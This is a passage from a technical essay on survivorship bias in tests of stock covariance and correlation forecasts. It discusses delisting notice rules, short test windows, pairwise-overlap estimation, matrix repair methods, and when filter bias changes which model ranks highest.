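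Bongiorno, Challet and Loeper provide evidence from real stocks without a test-window filter. Their method, the Average Oracle, replaces the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix with fixed values. They get these values by measuring how much portfolios found in one period varied in the next, then averaging over many pairs of periods. From 2006 to 2018, the method had a smaller squared error than nonlinear shrinkage, a formula that assumes stable correlations. When they shuffled the dates, nonlinear shrinkage did better. The network's results show the same pattern, so the benefit of learning from past changes probably doesn't come from the survivor filter alone. The evidence would be stronger if they had explained how they chose their 1,000 stocks.

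On real data, the network has lower errors than the cross-validated cleaner, but it has been tested only on surviving stocks. Its errors range from 0.0295 to 0.0297, against 0.0328 to 0.0329 for the cleaner, as the first group's share of 1,000 stocks varies from 10% to 40%. All of these tests use the same eight years of data and the same filter. They can't show whether the network also does better on pairs that include a company about to fail or be bought, because neither the training nor the test data included such pairs.

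The significance test can't account for the excluded stocks either. For each forecast date, Manolakis and colleagues compute the paired loss difference, which is one estimator's error minus another's on the same stocks. They then resample the dates 100,000 times to see how much the average difference varies, but every date is missing the same kind of stocks.

The method also treats forecast dates as independent, although forecasts made five trading days apart share 235 of their 240 test days. Eight years contain only about eight non-overlapping test windows, so the evidence for the network's lead is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, even for survivors.

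The tie at 250 stocks is the least secure result, because the network's error is only 0.0008 below the analytical cleaner's. A modest difference in how the two handle the missing pairs could give either one a clear lead.

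## Does a shorter test window solve the problem?

Manolakis and colleagues suggest making the test window so short that no stock can be delisted during it without warning. If every delisting becomes public at least one window length in advance, a researcher knows on the forecast date which stocks will leave. Dropping them then uses only public information, so an investor could have done the same.

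As before, let $L_i$ be the last date on which stock $i$ has a price and $H$ the length of the window. Let $A_i$ be the date on which the stock's departure became public. A filter applied at date $t$ drops every stock with $L_i < t+H$. It never uses future information if, for every stock that leaves,

$$L_i - A_i \ge H ,$$

because $A_i$ then always falls before $t$. The argument therefore depends on the shortest notice that investors ever get, and a long average notice doesn't help.

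### What US law requires

In the US, a delisting takes effect 10 days after the exchange or the company files Form 25 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An exchange that removes a company for breaking the exchange's rules must also announce its final decision at least 10 days before the delisting takes effect. eCFR's *Removal from listing and registration* gives the current text of the rule, 17 CFR 240.12d2-2.

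Investors get longer notice when a company chooses to leave an exchange. The company must tell the exchange and issue a press release at least 10 days before it files Form 25, which gives investors at least 20 days' notice in all. The draft rule would have let a company wait until it filed to tell the public (SEC, 2005). The New York Stock Exchange objected that it would then have to inform investors before the company did, so the SEC required the company to announce earlier.

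Manolakis and colleagues cite this rule as the reason for the ten-day window in their portfolio experiment. They say the shorter window reduces survivorship bias, but they don't claim that it eliminates the bias.

### Fewer stocks leave in a fortnight

A shorter window also helps when stocks leave without notice, because fewer have time to leave. The table uses an assumed steady exit rate of 6% per 240 trading days, as in the earlier example of 1,000 stocks. The last column gives the noise in one measured correlation between two unrelated stocks, and this noise rises as the window shrinks.

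| Test window (trading days) | Stocks leaving, per 1,000 | Pairs with at least one leaver | Standard error of a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5% | 0.33 |
| 21 | 5.4 | 1.1% | 0.22 |
| 60 | 15.3 | 3.0% | 0.13 |
| 120 | 30.5 | 6.0% | 0.09 |
| 240 | 60.0 | 11.6% | 0.065 |

A shorter window helps most in tests of correlations. A company that leaves on day 145 is missing entirely from a 240-day test. If the researcher runs a new ten-day test every fortnight, the company appears in fourteen of them and misses only the fifteenth. The data then include most of its slide towards bankruptcy or its jump on a takeover bid.

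The gain is much smaller for tests of returns, because a year contains 24 ten-day windows and the filter removes failing stocks from each. If 25 of 1,000 stocks fail during the year and lose 60%, while the other 975 gain 8%, a one-year filter overstates the average return by 1.7 points. If each failed company lost a third of its value before its last ten-day window and 40% of the remainder during it, the ten-day filter keeps the earlier loss and drops the later one. About one stock in 1,000 fails in each window, so the overstatement is about 0.04 points per window, or 1.0 point a year. Shortening the window from a year to ten days therefore reduces the annual error by only about 40%.

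### When the notice is too short

The ten days in the rule are calendar days, but the test window is ten trading days, which span two weeks. If an exchange files Form 25 the day after a forecast, the delisting takes effect eleven days after the forecast, inside the window. The longest window that always fits inside ten calendar days is six trading days, or five if there is a public holiday. The five-day exclusion in Bongiorno and colleagues' portfolio study is within this limit.

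Shortening the window a little further could fix this. A harder problem is that the legal notice period ends on the formal delisting date, which is often later than the last price on the exchange.

Takeovers are the most common example. Under paragraph (a) of the rule, the exchange files Form 25 after the deal has closed, when the old shares carry only a right to cash or other securities, so the filing gives no warning of the last trading day. Investors know about the bid, usually months ahead, but not exactly when shareholders, regulators and courts will let it close. A filter that drops a target whose deal closes on day 8 and keeps one whose deal closes on day 12 uses future information.

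The effect on measured risk is probably small, since targets of cash bids barely move while the deal is pending. But the filter removes targets whose deals close during the window and keeps those whose deals collapse, which stay listed and fall sharply. A cleaner rule would either drop every stock with a pending bid on the forecast date or keep them all.

Failures are more serious, because an exchange can stop trading in a stock before it files anything. Both the New York Stock Exchange and the American Stock Exchange stressed the importance of this power when the SEC consulted on the rule. The SEC confirmed that an exchange may publish its decision on the same day as it files Form 25. An exchange can therefore suspend trading, then announce the delisting, then file the form, so the ten days of notice begin after the last exchange price.

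A stock can be delisted with little warning, as Lehman Brothers was. The bank filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008, and CRSP's delisting date is Wednesday 17 September. A filter that drops any stock leaving within ten trading days would have removed Lehman from the forecasts made on the ten trading days from 3 to 16 September, eight of which were before the filing. A five-day filter would still have removed it from three forecasts made before the filing, those of 10, 11 and 12 September. Investors were certainly worried about Lehman by then, but they didn't know that its shares would leave the exchange the following week.

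Using a database that records the formal delisting date creates the opposite problem. A suspended stock can pass the filter because its formal delisting is still two weeks away, even though it has no exchange prices in the test window.

### Faster suspensions

US exchanges have been trying to remove very small companies more quickly. On 22 July 2026, the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring every listed company to keep a market value of at least $5 million. Goodwin's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million Market Value Continued Listing Requirement* (2026) explains that a company below that level for 30 consecutive business days gets no time to recover before Nasdaq suspends its shares. An appeal normally delays a Nasdaq delisting, but under this rule the shares would stay suspended during the appeal.

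Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing* (2026) sets out the timetable. Nasdaq sends the company a letter on the business day after the 30th day and suspends trading two business days later. The company has four business days from receiving the letter to disclose it, so if the letter arrives on a Monday, trading on Nasdaq stops on Wednesday and the company can wait until Friday to tell its shareholders. Nasdaq files Form 25 only after the company has lost its appeal or given up the right to one, which could be months after the last Nasdaq price.

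Share prices and share counts are public, so anyone can count the 30 days. A researcher could predict these suspensions without using future data, but only by running the count for every small company on every date. A filter that relies on the ten-day notice would miss these suspensions.

The rule is not in force. The SEC staff's approval was automatically stayed on 29 July because several parties gave notice that they would ask the agency's commissioners to review it. Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard* (2026) notes that the commissioners have no deadline to decide and that the case could go to a federal appeals court. A Chinese news item dated 9 December, CFi.CN's *SEC暂缓小市值公司快速除名新规 法律挑战引市场关注* (2026), reports that the SEC approved a $5 million rule in November and has now paused it while an appeals court considers a challenge. It names the exchange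 as NYSE American, a smaller sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange. That may be a mistake, since the threshold, the 30-day period and the challenger, a coalition of small public companies, all match the Nasdaq case.

NYSE American has its own new rule, which the SEC approved on 14 August 2026. According to Pryor Cashman's *NYSE American’s Proposed $0.25 Floor Price Approved By SEC* (2026), from 1 July 2027 the exchange will immediately suspend any stock that closes below $0.25 on any trading day. A stock could close at $0.26 on Monday and $0.24 on Tuesday, and be suspended without notice.

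Neither rule affects the experiments of Manolakis and colleagues, which use the 1,000 largest companies, require a share price of at least $10 and stop in 2024. The rules matter for future tests on the whole market, such as forecasts of returns for about 5,000 stocks a month. The number of affected companies could vary widely from year to year. Goodwin cites an SEC analysis finding that two companies would have failed the $5 million test in 2021 and 140 in 2023.

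### Filtering on the notice itself

All these gaps arise because the filter uses the date a stock actually left, as if investors had already been told. On each forecast date, a researcher can instead drop only stocks for which a public notice already exists, such as a Form 25, a company's press release about leaving, or an agreed takeover. Every other stock stays in the test. If one of them then leaves without warning, the researcher scores it like any other holding, using its delisting return.

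This is practical for recent data because the SEC has required companies and exchanges to file Form 25 on EDGAR, its public online database, since April 2006. Before then, companies delisting voluntarily and exchanges removing companies for breaking their rules applied on paper, and the SEC usually approved an exchange's application ten days after receiving it. Notice periods in the 1990s were therefore similar to current ones, but they would be hard to reconstruct for a network whose training data start in 1995.

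A notice-based filter would keep the selection of stocks free of look-ahead bias whether the test window was ten days or 240, so the window would no longer have to match the notice period. A short window would still leave fewer unexpected exits to score, which helps most with correlation forecasts.

### What ten days can measure

The standard error of a correlation measured over $T$ days is roughly

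$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{T-1}},$$

where $\rho$ is the true correlation. For two unrelated stocks this is 0.33 with ten days and 0.065 with 240. Typical correlations between US stocks are perhaps 0.3, so a ten-day measurement is often off by as much as the quantity itself.

Correlations estimated from real returns over a short window are less accurate than the formula implies, because a single bad day can dominate the window. Suppose two stocks are unrelated on ordinary days, when each moves by about 1.5%, and both fall 8% on the same day. Their measured correlation is about 0.74 over a ten-day window that includes the fall, and about 0.11 over 240 days. A fall like that usually hits most of the market, so averaging over thousands of pairs doesn't remove the error.

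This noise affects every model in the test, and most of it cancels when the researcher compares two of them. Let $c$ be the true correlation, $e$ the noise in its measurement, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the two forecasts. The paired loss difference for one pair of stocks is

$$(f_A-c-e)^2-(f_B-c-e)^2=(f_A-c)^2-(f_B-c)^2-2(f_A-f_B)\,e .$$

The large term $e^2$ has dropped out, leaving the true difference in accuracy and a term that averages to zero if the noise does. So the noise makes it harder to detect a difference between two models but mostly doesn't favour either of them.

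The cancellation isn't perfect, because correlations measured over few days are slightly too low on average. For a true correlation of 0.3, the shortfall is about 0.014 with ten days and 0.0006 with 240. If model A's forecasts are on average 0.05 higher than model B's, the ten-day shortfall adds about 0.0014 to A's disadvantage. This isn't negligible, since the network's lead over the cross-validated cleaner in the one-year test was only 0.0032.

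The noise also makes any lead look smaller as a percentage. The term $e^2$ averages roughly 0.1 in a ten-day window, more than three times the network's error in the one-year test. Even if both models forecast the true correlations exactly as well as before, the network's lead would shrink from 10% of the cleaner's error to about 2.5%.

A researcher can recover some of the lost power by using every ten-day window. One year contains 24 separate ten-day windows, and averaging 24 measurements that each have a standard error of 0.33 gives a standard error of 0.068, about the same as for a single 240-day window. An eight-year test has about 200 ten-day windows but only eight one-year windows. Having more windows makes it easier to judge whether a lead is luck, because they cover more separate market events.

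### A different forecast

Shortening the window also changes what the model has to forecast. Correlations often jump during a panic and then drift back over the following months. A model that uses last month's correlations as its forecast may do well over the next two weeks and badly over the next year. Another model can do the reverse, so a ranking of models from ten-day windows may not hold for an investor who trades once a year.

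The network of Manolakis and colleagues seemed to lead in the one-year test because it had learned how correlations tend to change. Correlations usually drift less in ten days, so that skill is probably less useful in a ten-day test.

### The ten-day experiment

Ten days of returns are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 500 stocks. The estimated matrix would assign zero variance to at least 491 linearly independent portfolios, which is obviously wrong. Manolakis and colleagues therefore score a single portfolio in their ten-day experiment.

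Each trial draws 500 stocks and splits them into groups of 300 and 200. The task is to build a portfolio from the 200 that tracks an equal-weighted portfolio of the 300 as closely as possible. The score is the tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the two portfolios' daily returns over the next ten trading days. The estimation window and yearly retraining are the same as in the one-year test, and there are 3,200 trials for each year from 2017 to 2024.

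Copying the target requires two blocks of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma_{XX}$ for the covariances among the 200 stocks and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for those between the two groups. If $w_Y$ holds the target's weights, the best copy is $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}w_Y$, plus an adjustment that makes the weights add up to one. The network learns to clean both blocks by minimising the tracking error directly. In the test, every method except the equal-weighted copy feeds its estimates into the same optimiser, which doesn't allow short positions.

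| Method | Average tracking error, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.02130 |
| Sample estimate | 0.02368 |
| Five-factor model | 0.02384 |
| Equal weights in the 200 stocks | 0.02457 |
| Three-factor model | 0.02534 |
| Cross-validated cleaner | 0.03364 |
| Analytical cleaner | 0.04957 |

The factor models explain each stock's return by its exposure to three or five market-wide portfolios. The two cleaners at the bottom use different shrinkage formulas for the covariances among the 200 stocks.

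The network's average error is 10% lower than that of the sample estimate, the next-best method, and it had the lowest error in all eight years. Its error was about 6% lower than the five-factor model's in 2019 and 9% lower than the sample estimate's in 2021. If the errors are annual figures, as their size suggests, the network's copy typically differs from the target by about 0.13% a day and the sample estimate's by about 0.15%.

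This is better evidence than the one-year test for two reasons. First, the filter can have removed only a few stocks. At an exit rate of 6% a year, it would remove about 1.3 of the 500 stocks per trial, and probably fewer among large companies. Second, the eight years contain far more separate windows, so the network's lead is less likely to come from a handful of events.

Omitting a few failures could still affect a risk measure. If one of the 300 target stocks loses 40% in a day, the target falls by 0.13%, which is an ordinary day's tracking error. If the copying portfolio has 2% of its money in that stock, it loses 0.8%, about six times the usual daily error. Methods that concentrate money in a few stocks would lose the most from failures, and a test without failures makes them look safer than they are.

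The experiment gives weaker support for the one-year result because more than the window changed. The ten-day network is a separate model with extra parts that estimate volatilities and clean the covariances among the 200 stocks. Unlike the other methods, it was also trained to optimize the score used in the test. Its 10% lead therefore reflects all of these differences together and can't be credited to the cleaning of correlations between the groups.

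The ranking of the other methods also changed. The cross-validated cleaner predicted next year's correlations with less error than the sample estimate, but here its tracking error is 42% higher, and even equal weights do better. Manolakis and colleagues conclude that a lower matrix error doesn't guarantee a better copy of a portfolio. The shorter window may also have contributed. Separating its effect from that of the change in error measure would require a one-year tracking-error test or a ten-day matrix test, and they report neither.

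## Can correlations be computed from overlapping observations instead?

Pairwise-overlap estimation computes each correlation from the dates on which both stocks have data. A company that leaves the exchange on day 90 of a 240-day test window contributes 90 days to the test, whereas a full-horizon survival filter removes the company entirely. Manolakis and colleagues list pairwise-overlap estimation as a remedy for their one-year experiment and warn that it can produce indefinite matrices, but they don't try it.

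Let $M_{ti}$ equal 1 if stock $i$ has a return on day $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The table of these ones and zeros is called a mask. The number of days that stocks $i$ and $j$ share is

$$T_{ij}=\sum_t M_{ti}M_{tj}.$$

The usual method takes those $T_{ij}$ days, computes both stocks' means and standard deviations from them alone, and works out an ordinary correlation. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Bongiorno and Villassero use a variant that computes each stock's mean $\hat\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ only once, from all the data the stock has:

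$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{T_{ij}}\sum_t Z_{ti}Z_{tj},\qquad Z_{ti}=M_{ti}\,\frac{R_{ti}-\hat\mu_i}{\hat\sigma_i},$$

where $R_{ti}$ is the return. If two stocks share no days, they set the entry to zero. The variant uses more of the data, but its entries can exceed 1. Suppose a company lists during a turbulent stretch in which an older stock is twice as volatile as over its full history. If their correlation over the shared days is 0.6, the entry comes out at 1.2.

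### Young stocks and departing stocks

Using overlapping observations has different effects in the two windows. In the estimation window, it lets a researcher keep recently listed stocks. A company that listed 400 trading days ago has no 1,200-day record, but it shares 400 days with every older company, which is enough for a rough correlation. This calculation uses only past records, so it relies on no future information.

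Using overlapping observations lets the researcher score stocks that leave partway through the test window. Gaps in this window appear after the decision date, often because of a takeover or a bankruptcy. If 6% of stocks leave at an even rate over 240 days, a filter that requires data for the full horizon drops the 11.6% of pairs that contain a leaver. Using overlapping observations loses only the days after each exit, about 5.9% of all pair-days.

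The recovered days can change the measured correlation a lot. In the earlier example, a $100 stock receives a $130 cash offer. Suppose the bid arrives on day 60 and the deal closes on day 140. The overlap then contains 60 ordinary days, a jump of 25.5%, and 80 days of nearly flat prices. If the market moves by about 1% a day, the stock's correlation with it is about 0.2 over all 140 days, compared with 0.5 before the bid. A model that forecast 0.5 made a large error, which the survival filter would have excluded from the test.

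### How valid correlations make an invalid matrix

Suppose stock A has a correlation of 0.8 with stock B and 0.8 with stock C, while B and C have a correlation of 0.2. Each figure is plausible, but they can't all be true over the same days. If A's correlation with both of the others is 0.8, theirs with each other must be at least 0.28. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.8\\0.8&1&0.2\\0.8&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

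has a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.036, so it is indefinite. If each stock has a variance of 1, a portfolio with one unit each of B and C and 1.5 units short of A has variance

$$1.5^2+1+1+2\,(0.2-1.5\times0.8-1.5\times0.8)=-0.15,$$

which is impossible.

A single departure can cause this. Suppose A and C trade for all 100 days of a test window, and B leaves after day 40. Over the first 40 days, the correlations are 0.8 for A and B, 0.2 for B and C, and 0.7 for A and C, which is a valid combination. A and C then move more closely together, so their correlation over the full 100 days is 0.8. The researcher combines B's 40-day correlations with the 100-day correlation for A and C, and gets the matrix above.

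Large correlation matrices are especially prone to negative eigenvalues. With 1,000 stocks and 240 days, at least 761 eigenvalues are zero even if no data are missing, so a slight inconsistency between entries will usually push some of them below zero.

### Which scores can cope

Indefiniteness does not affect an average squared error taken entry by entry, because this score compares each forecast correlation with the measured one and does not require the measured correlations to form a positive semidefinite matrix. The one-year score of Manolakis and colleagues is an average of this kind. Their table also covers only correlations between two separate groups of stocks, so the score never uses a full square matrix. Indefiniteness was therefore a weak reason to avoid overlap in that experiment.

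Scores that need a portfolio's variance or the inverse of the matrix do break. The variance $w^\top\Sigma w$ can come out negative, as it just did. If an optimiser may sell short, it can reduce the apparent risk without limit by scaling up such a portfolio. The formula for the minimum-variance portfolio,

$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

requires an inverse, and inverting the matrix turns the eigenvalue of −0.036 into −28. In the three-stock example, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$ is $(5,-2.5,-2.5)$, which adds up to zero, so the formula divides by zero. A ban on short positions hides the trouble here because every correlation is positive, but the matrix is still wrong.

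A researcher can score a portfolio without the test-window matrix by measuring the daily returns the portfolio earned, with delisted holdings settled as they would be in a brokerage account. The covariance matrix for the estimation window is harder to avoid because an optimiser needs it as input. Most work on repairing indefinite matrices concerns that case.

### Moving to the nearest valid matrix

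*Computing the Nearest Correlation Matrix* (Higham, 2002) gives a method for finding the valid correlation matrix closest to an invalid one, measured by the sum of squared changes to the entries. The method alternates between setting negative eigenvalues to zero, which moves the diagonal entries away from 1, and resetting the diagonal to 1, which can make some eigenvalues negative again. With an adjustment at each round, it converges on the nearest valid matrix. In the three-stock example, the correlations of 0.8 become 0.779 and the 0.2 becomes 0.214.

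These changes are small, but the smallest eigenvalue is now exactly zero, so holding one unit each of B and C while shorting 1.56 units of A appears to carry no risk. Cahan, Bai and Ng (2021), in *Factor-Based Imputation of Missing Values and Covariances in Panel Data*, warn that such a matrix implies an infinite Sharpe ratio and that the hedges it suggests would fail in practice. The repaired matrix needs a further step before it is inverted, such as setting a small positive minimum for the eigenvalues.

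In a later software guide, *The nearest correlation matrix*, Higham (2013) generally prefers a faster algorithm based on Newton's method and keeps alternating projections for problems with extra constraints. The code also accepts a weight for each stock, so a researcher can let the correlations of stocks with short records change more.

*Performance evaluation of volatility estimation methods for Exabel* (2022) estimates covariances pair by pair from daily returns for 28,629 companies, and switches to the nearest positive definite matrix when necessary. It also replaces any variance it can't estimate with zero, so a company with no data in the window adds no volatility to a portfolio. This is the same mistake as filling a delisted stock's returns with zeros.

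### Filling the gaps with common factors

Cahan and colleagues avoid the pairwise matrix by filling in the missing returns first. They extract a few common factors from the stocks with complete records. These factors are portfolios that account for most of the stocks' shared movement. They then regress each incomplete stock's returns on the factors over the days when it traded, and fill in its missing returns with the values that the factors predict.

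A filled-in return contains only the common part of the stock's movement, so the stock looks calmer than it is. If a stock lacks a share $g$ of its days, and the factors explain a share $R^2$ of its variance $\sigma^2$, the filled-in series has a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\,\bigl(1-g\,(1-R^2)\bigr).$$

With half the days missing and an $R^2$ of 0.3, the estimated variance is 65% of the true variance. Cahan and colleagues correct this by adding a randomly drawn residual from the stock's own history to each filled-in return. They repeat the draw many times and average the resulting covariance matrices. In simulations with 100 stocks, 339 months and 15% of the data missing, this cut the typical error in the incomplete stocks' variances by about 70%. The averaged matrix was also invertible when there were more stocks than dates, although the individual matrices were not.

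*Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors* (2026) fits a factor model directly to whichever returns exist on each date, without filling in the missing ones. It chooses the parameters that make the observed returns most likely under a normal distribution.

### Borrowing from longer histories

Stambaugh (1997), in *Analyzing Investments Whose Histories Differ in Length*, starts from the observation that a long history says something about assets with short ones too. Suppose stock A has 1,200 days of data and stock B only the last 300. The researcher regresses B on A over the shared 300 days, which gives a slope $\beta$ and a residual variance $\sigma_e^2$, and then applies them to A's variance over the full 1,200 days:

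$$\sigma_B^2=\sigma_e^2+\beta^2\sigma_A^2,\qquad \sigma_{AB}=\beta\,\sigma_A^2 .$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1.2 and the residual standard deviation is 1.5%. If A's daily volatility was 1% in the last 300 days but 1.5% over the whole period, the formula adjusts for B having listed in a calm period by raising B's estimated volatility from 1.9% to 2.3% and its correlation with A from 0.62 to 0.77.

With many stocks, the researcher sorts them by length of history and regresses each on all those with longer histories. *On estimating covariances between many assets with histories of highly variable length* (Gramacy, Lee and Silva, 2007) cites Stambaugh's result that the resulting matrix is positive definite as long as its components are. Ordinary regression works only if each stock has more days of data than there are stocks with longer histories. Stambaugh's demonstration used 22 assets, and the 2007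 paper extends the method to thousands of stocks with regressions that shrink or combine the predictors, including ridge regression, the lasso and principal components.

They also tested it on portfolios. Every April from 1972, they drew 250 US stocks with at least 12 months of returns, built a minimum-variance portfolio without short positions, and held it for a year. Annual volatility was 18.3% with the estimate that used only the months common to all 250 stocks, and 13.2% with sequential regression with principal components. But keeping young stocks does not always give the lowest risk. Dropping every stock with less than 60 months of data gave a volatility of 12.9%, the lowest in the comparison, with a lower return (13.2% a year against 14.3%).

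Gramacy and colleagues handle stocks that start trading late but leave out stocks that stop trading, since an investor can only buy what is still listed. Their method could in principle handle a test window, where every stock starts on day one and some leave early. They saw no use for this in portfolio construction, but it would be useful for scoring forecasts.

I would be wary of any repair that fills in the test window, though.

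A target filled in by a factor model contains that model's assumptions, so the test would favour forecasts that share them. The raw overlap correlations are the safer target, since the entry-by-entry score can use them without repair.

### A repair that a network learns

Bongiorno and Villassero train a network with about 7,400 parameters to repair and shrink the pairwise matrix in one step. Existing shrinkage formulas don't apply to this matrix because they assume that every entry comes from the same days.

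It first scales each past return according to its age and compresses extreme values, using five learned parameters. A small sub-network then adjusts each stock's measured volatility, taking into account how many days of data the stock has.

For the correlations, the program computes the pairwise matrix $C$ and splits it into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, some of them negative. It also needs to know how reliable each eigenvector is, because a single sample length no longer applies to the whole matrix. For eigenvector $k$, with weight $Q_{ik}$ on stock $i$, it computes an average overlap:

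$$\tau_k=\sum_{i,j}Q_{ik}^2\,T_{ij}\,Q_{jk}^2 .$$

An eigenvector split equally between a stock with 1,200 days and one with only the latest 200 has a $\tau_k$ of 450. With complete data, $\tau_k$ is the length of the window.

A recurrent network processes the list of eigenvalues in both directions, along with each $\tau_k$ and the number of stocks. For each eigenvalue, it outputs a replacement for the inverse, using a function whose output is always positive. The program then rebuilds the matrix from the original eigenvectors, rescales it so that the diagonal is one, and multiplies the volatilities back in. The result is always positive definite. Training minimises the variance of the resulting minimum-variance portfolio over the next five days.

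They tested the network from 2000 to 2025 on the point-in-time universe of up to 1,500 US stocks described earlier, in which 17.15% of the stock-and-date combinations lacked a full 1,200-day history. Every method fed its matrix to the same optimiser, which allowed no short positions, and the results are after trading costs:

| Method | Treatment of incomplete histories | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio | Effective number of holdings |
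|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Overlap, learned repair | 11.17% | 0.81 | 58 |
| Factor imputation | Fills gaps from common factors | 14.08% | 0.58 | 23 |
| Nearest matrix, resampled | Overlap, repair averaged over 25 resamples | 14.46% | 0.56 | 20 |
| Nearest matrix | Overlap, one repair | 14.74% | 0.58 | 19 |
| Shrinkage formula | Uses only dates with complete data | 15.54% | 0.56 | 754 |
| Sample estimate | Uses only dates with complete data | 16.25% | 0.25 | 35 |
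| Sequential ridge regression | Borrows from longer histories | 18.07% | 0.27 | 15 |
| Equal weights | None needed | 20.90% | 0.44 | 1,497 |

The network's portfolio was about 21% less volatile than factor imputation's, the next best. It also had the highest return, 9.3% a year, and its worst fall from peak to trough was 41%, against 49% to 70% for the other estimators. Trading costs reduced its return by 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with 3.1 for factor imputation, which made larger trades in fewer stocks. A statistical procedure that discards methods with significantly larger losses kept only the network, even at the 0.1% level.

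The lead is large, but it doesn't show how much the treatment of overlaps contributed. The network also learned how to weight old returns and adjust volatilities, and it trained on the quantity the test measured. Bongiorno and Villassero leave separating these effects to future work.

Some of the competing methods were also weak. Two of them used only dates on which every selected stock had data, and the selection rule requires an unbroken record of only 20 days. One company that listed a month earlier could therefore reduce the sample for all 1,500 stocks to about 20 days. The sequential method used ridge regression, which had the highest volatility of the regression variants that Gramacy and colleagues compared without a market factor. No test runs the same network only on stocks with full histories. Bongiorno and Villassero argue that an investor's mandate may fix the list of stocks, which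 would rule out dropping those with short histories.

This experiment tests overlap only in the inputs. The score is what the simulated account earned, so no correlation from an incomplete test window enters the results. The experiment supports using overlap to keep young stocks in a portfolio model, but it does not test whether overlap gives a fair score for stocks that leave.

### Gaps that depend on the outcome

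The statistical theory of incomplete data mostly assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Minimax Rate-optimal Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices with Incomplete Data*, derive the best accuracy that any covariance estimator can achieve under that assumption. Gramacy and colleagues call the assumption tenuous even when data are missing only because stocks listed at different times.

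The assumption that returns are missing for reasons unrelated to their values is usually false for delistings. Cahan and colleagues note that their method can handle gaps left by mergers if the mergers are unrelated to the common factors, but not gaps left by bankruptcies whose probability depends on those factors, as it does when bankruptcies become more common in a slump.

Suppose that most pairs of stocks have a correlation of 0.3 in the first half of a one-year test window and 0.6 in the second half, when the market slumps. If volatility stays the same, survivors' correlations over the whole year are about 0.45. A company that fails at the start of the slump has only first-half data, so its measured correlations are about 0.3. A model that forecast 0.45 for every pair appears wrong about the failed company because its one-year forecast is compared with a six-month outcome. The company's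 correlations might have risen like the others' had it kept trading.

Correlations computed from overlapping observations also omit the delisting return. Adding it as one more day of data makes the correlation depend mostly on how the other stock moved that day. For example, suppose a stock trades for 40 days with daily moves of 2% and a correlation of 0.5 with a similar stock, then loses 60% on day 41. The measured correlation is about 0.25 if the other stock falls by 2% that day, and about −0.05 if it rises by 2%. A score based on portfolio returns is therefore a better way to account for the loss.

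### Weighting pairs by overlap

Correlations from short overlaps are very noisy. For a true correlation of 0.3, the squared noise averages about 0.09 with ten shared days and 0.0035 with 240. If 6% of stocks leave at an even rate and every pair counts equally, the 11.6% of pairs that include a departing stock produce about 40% of the noise in the average score. Most of this noise, but not all, cancels when two models are compared, as it does with short test windows.

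The obvious response is to weight each pair by the number of days it shares:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,(f_{ij}-c_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the forecast and $c_{ij}$ the measured correlation. Since the noise falls roughly in proportion to the number of days, every pair now adds about the same amount of it.

However, pairs that include a leaver now carry only 6% of the weight. A company that disappears after day 10 gets one twenty-fourth of a survivor's weight, while one that leaves on day 230 gets almost full weight. The weights favour slow declines over sudden collapses, which brings back part of the survivorship bias that using overlapping observations was meant to remove. Requiring a minimum overlap has a similar effect, and a minimum of 240 days is the same as the full-horizon filter.

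Day weights are reasonable for measuring the error on a typical day when an investor could hold both stocks. They are poor for testing how well a model handles companies that are about to vanish, because those companies get very little weight.

Survey statisticians often weight in the opposite direction, giving more weight to observations that were likely to go missing. Cahan and colleagues describe this method, called inverse probability weighting. If only 80% of small companies still trade on day 120, each remaining one counts 1.25 times to stand in for those that left. This removes the bias only if exits depend on things the researcher can observe, such as company size. Among companies of the same size, the ones that failed probably behaved differently from the ones that kept trading, and reweighting the survivors cannot recover that difference.

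## Can the choice of filter change which model wins, and how can a study show it?

Researchers who test only surviving stocks often defend the choice by saying that they are comparing models, not estimating profits. If survivorship bias raises every model's score by about the same amount, the error cancels when they subtract one score from another.

Kakushadze and Yu (2016), in *Statistical Risk Models*, acknowledge survivorship bias in their test but argue that it should affect every model about equally, because all the models follow statistical rules that take no account of which stocks are in the universe. They compare several ways of estimating a covariance matrix by using each one in the same trading strategy, which buys stocks that fell overnight, shorts stocks that rose, and closes every position by the end of the day. The test covers 1,260 trading days up to September 2014. Every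 21 days, they pick the 2,000 most heavily traded stocks, but only from tickers that still had price histories on Yahoo Finance in September 2014.

They leave out trading costs on similar grounds, and there the argument is stronger. Every version of the strategy invests $20 million in the morning and sells everything by the evening, so costs proportional to the amount traded are the same for all of them. The design doesn't guarantee that the survivorship error is also the same, though it may well be similar, since every version trades on the same forecast and none holds a stock overnight. That reasoning doesn't apply to models that pick different stocks or hold them for a year.

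Manolakis and colleagues rely on the same idea when they justify their one-year survival filter by saying that they aim to compare estimators.

### When the error cancels

Suppose a researcher scores models A and B on the same stocks. Let $d$ be the average paired loss difference, A's error minus B's, over all eligible stocks. Let $d_S$ be its average over the survivors and $d_L$ its average over the leavers. If a share $q$ of the stocks leaves during the test window, then

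$$d=(1-q)\,d_S+q\,d_L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_S-d=q\,(d_S-d_L).$$

This is the earlier formula for the error in an average, applied to the difference between two models. The error in the comparison is zero only if A's advantage over B is the same among leavers as among survivors. Leavers can be hard to forecast without affecting the comparison, as long as they add the same amount to both models' errors.

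Leavers might instead multiply both models' errors by the same factor. If both errors double, the gap between them doubles too, so the filtered test understates the better model's lead but still ranks the two correctly.

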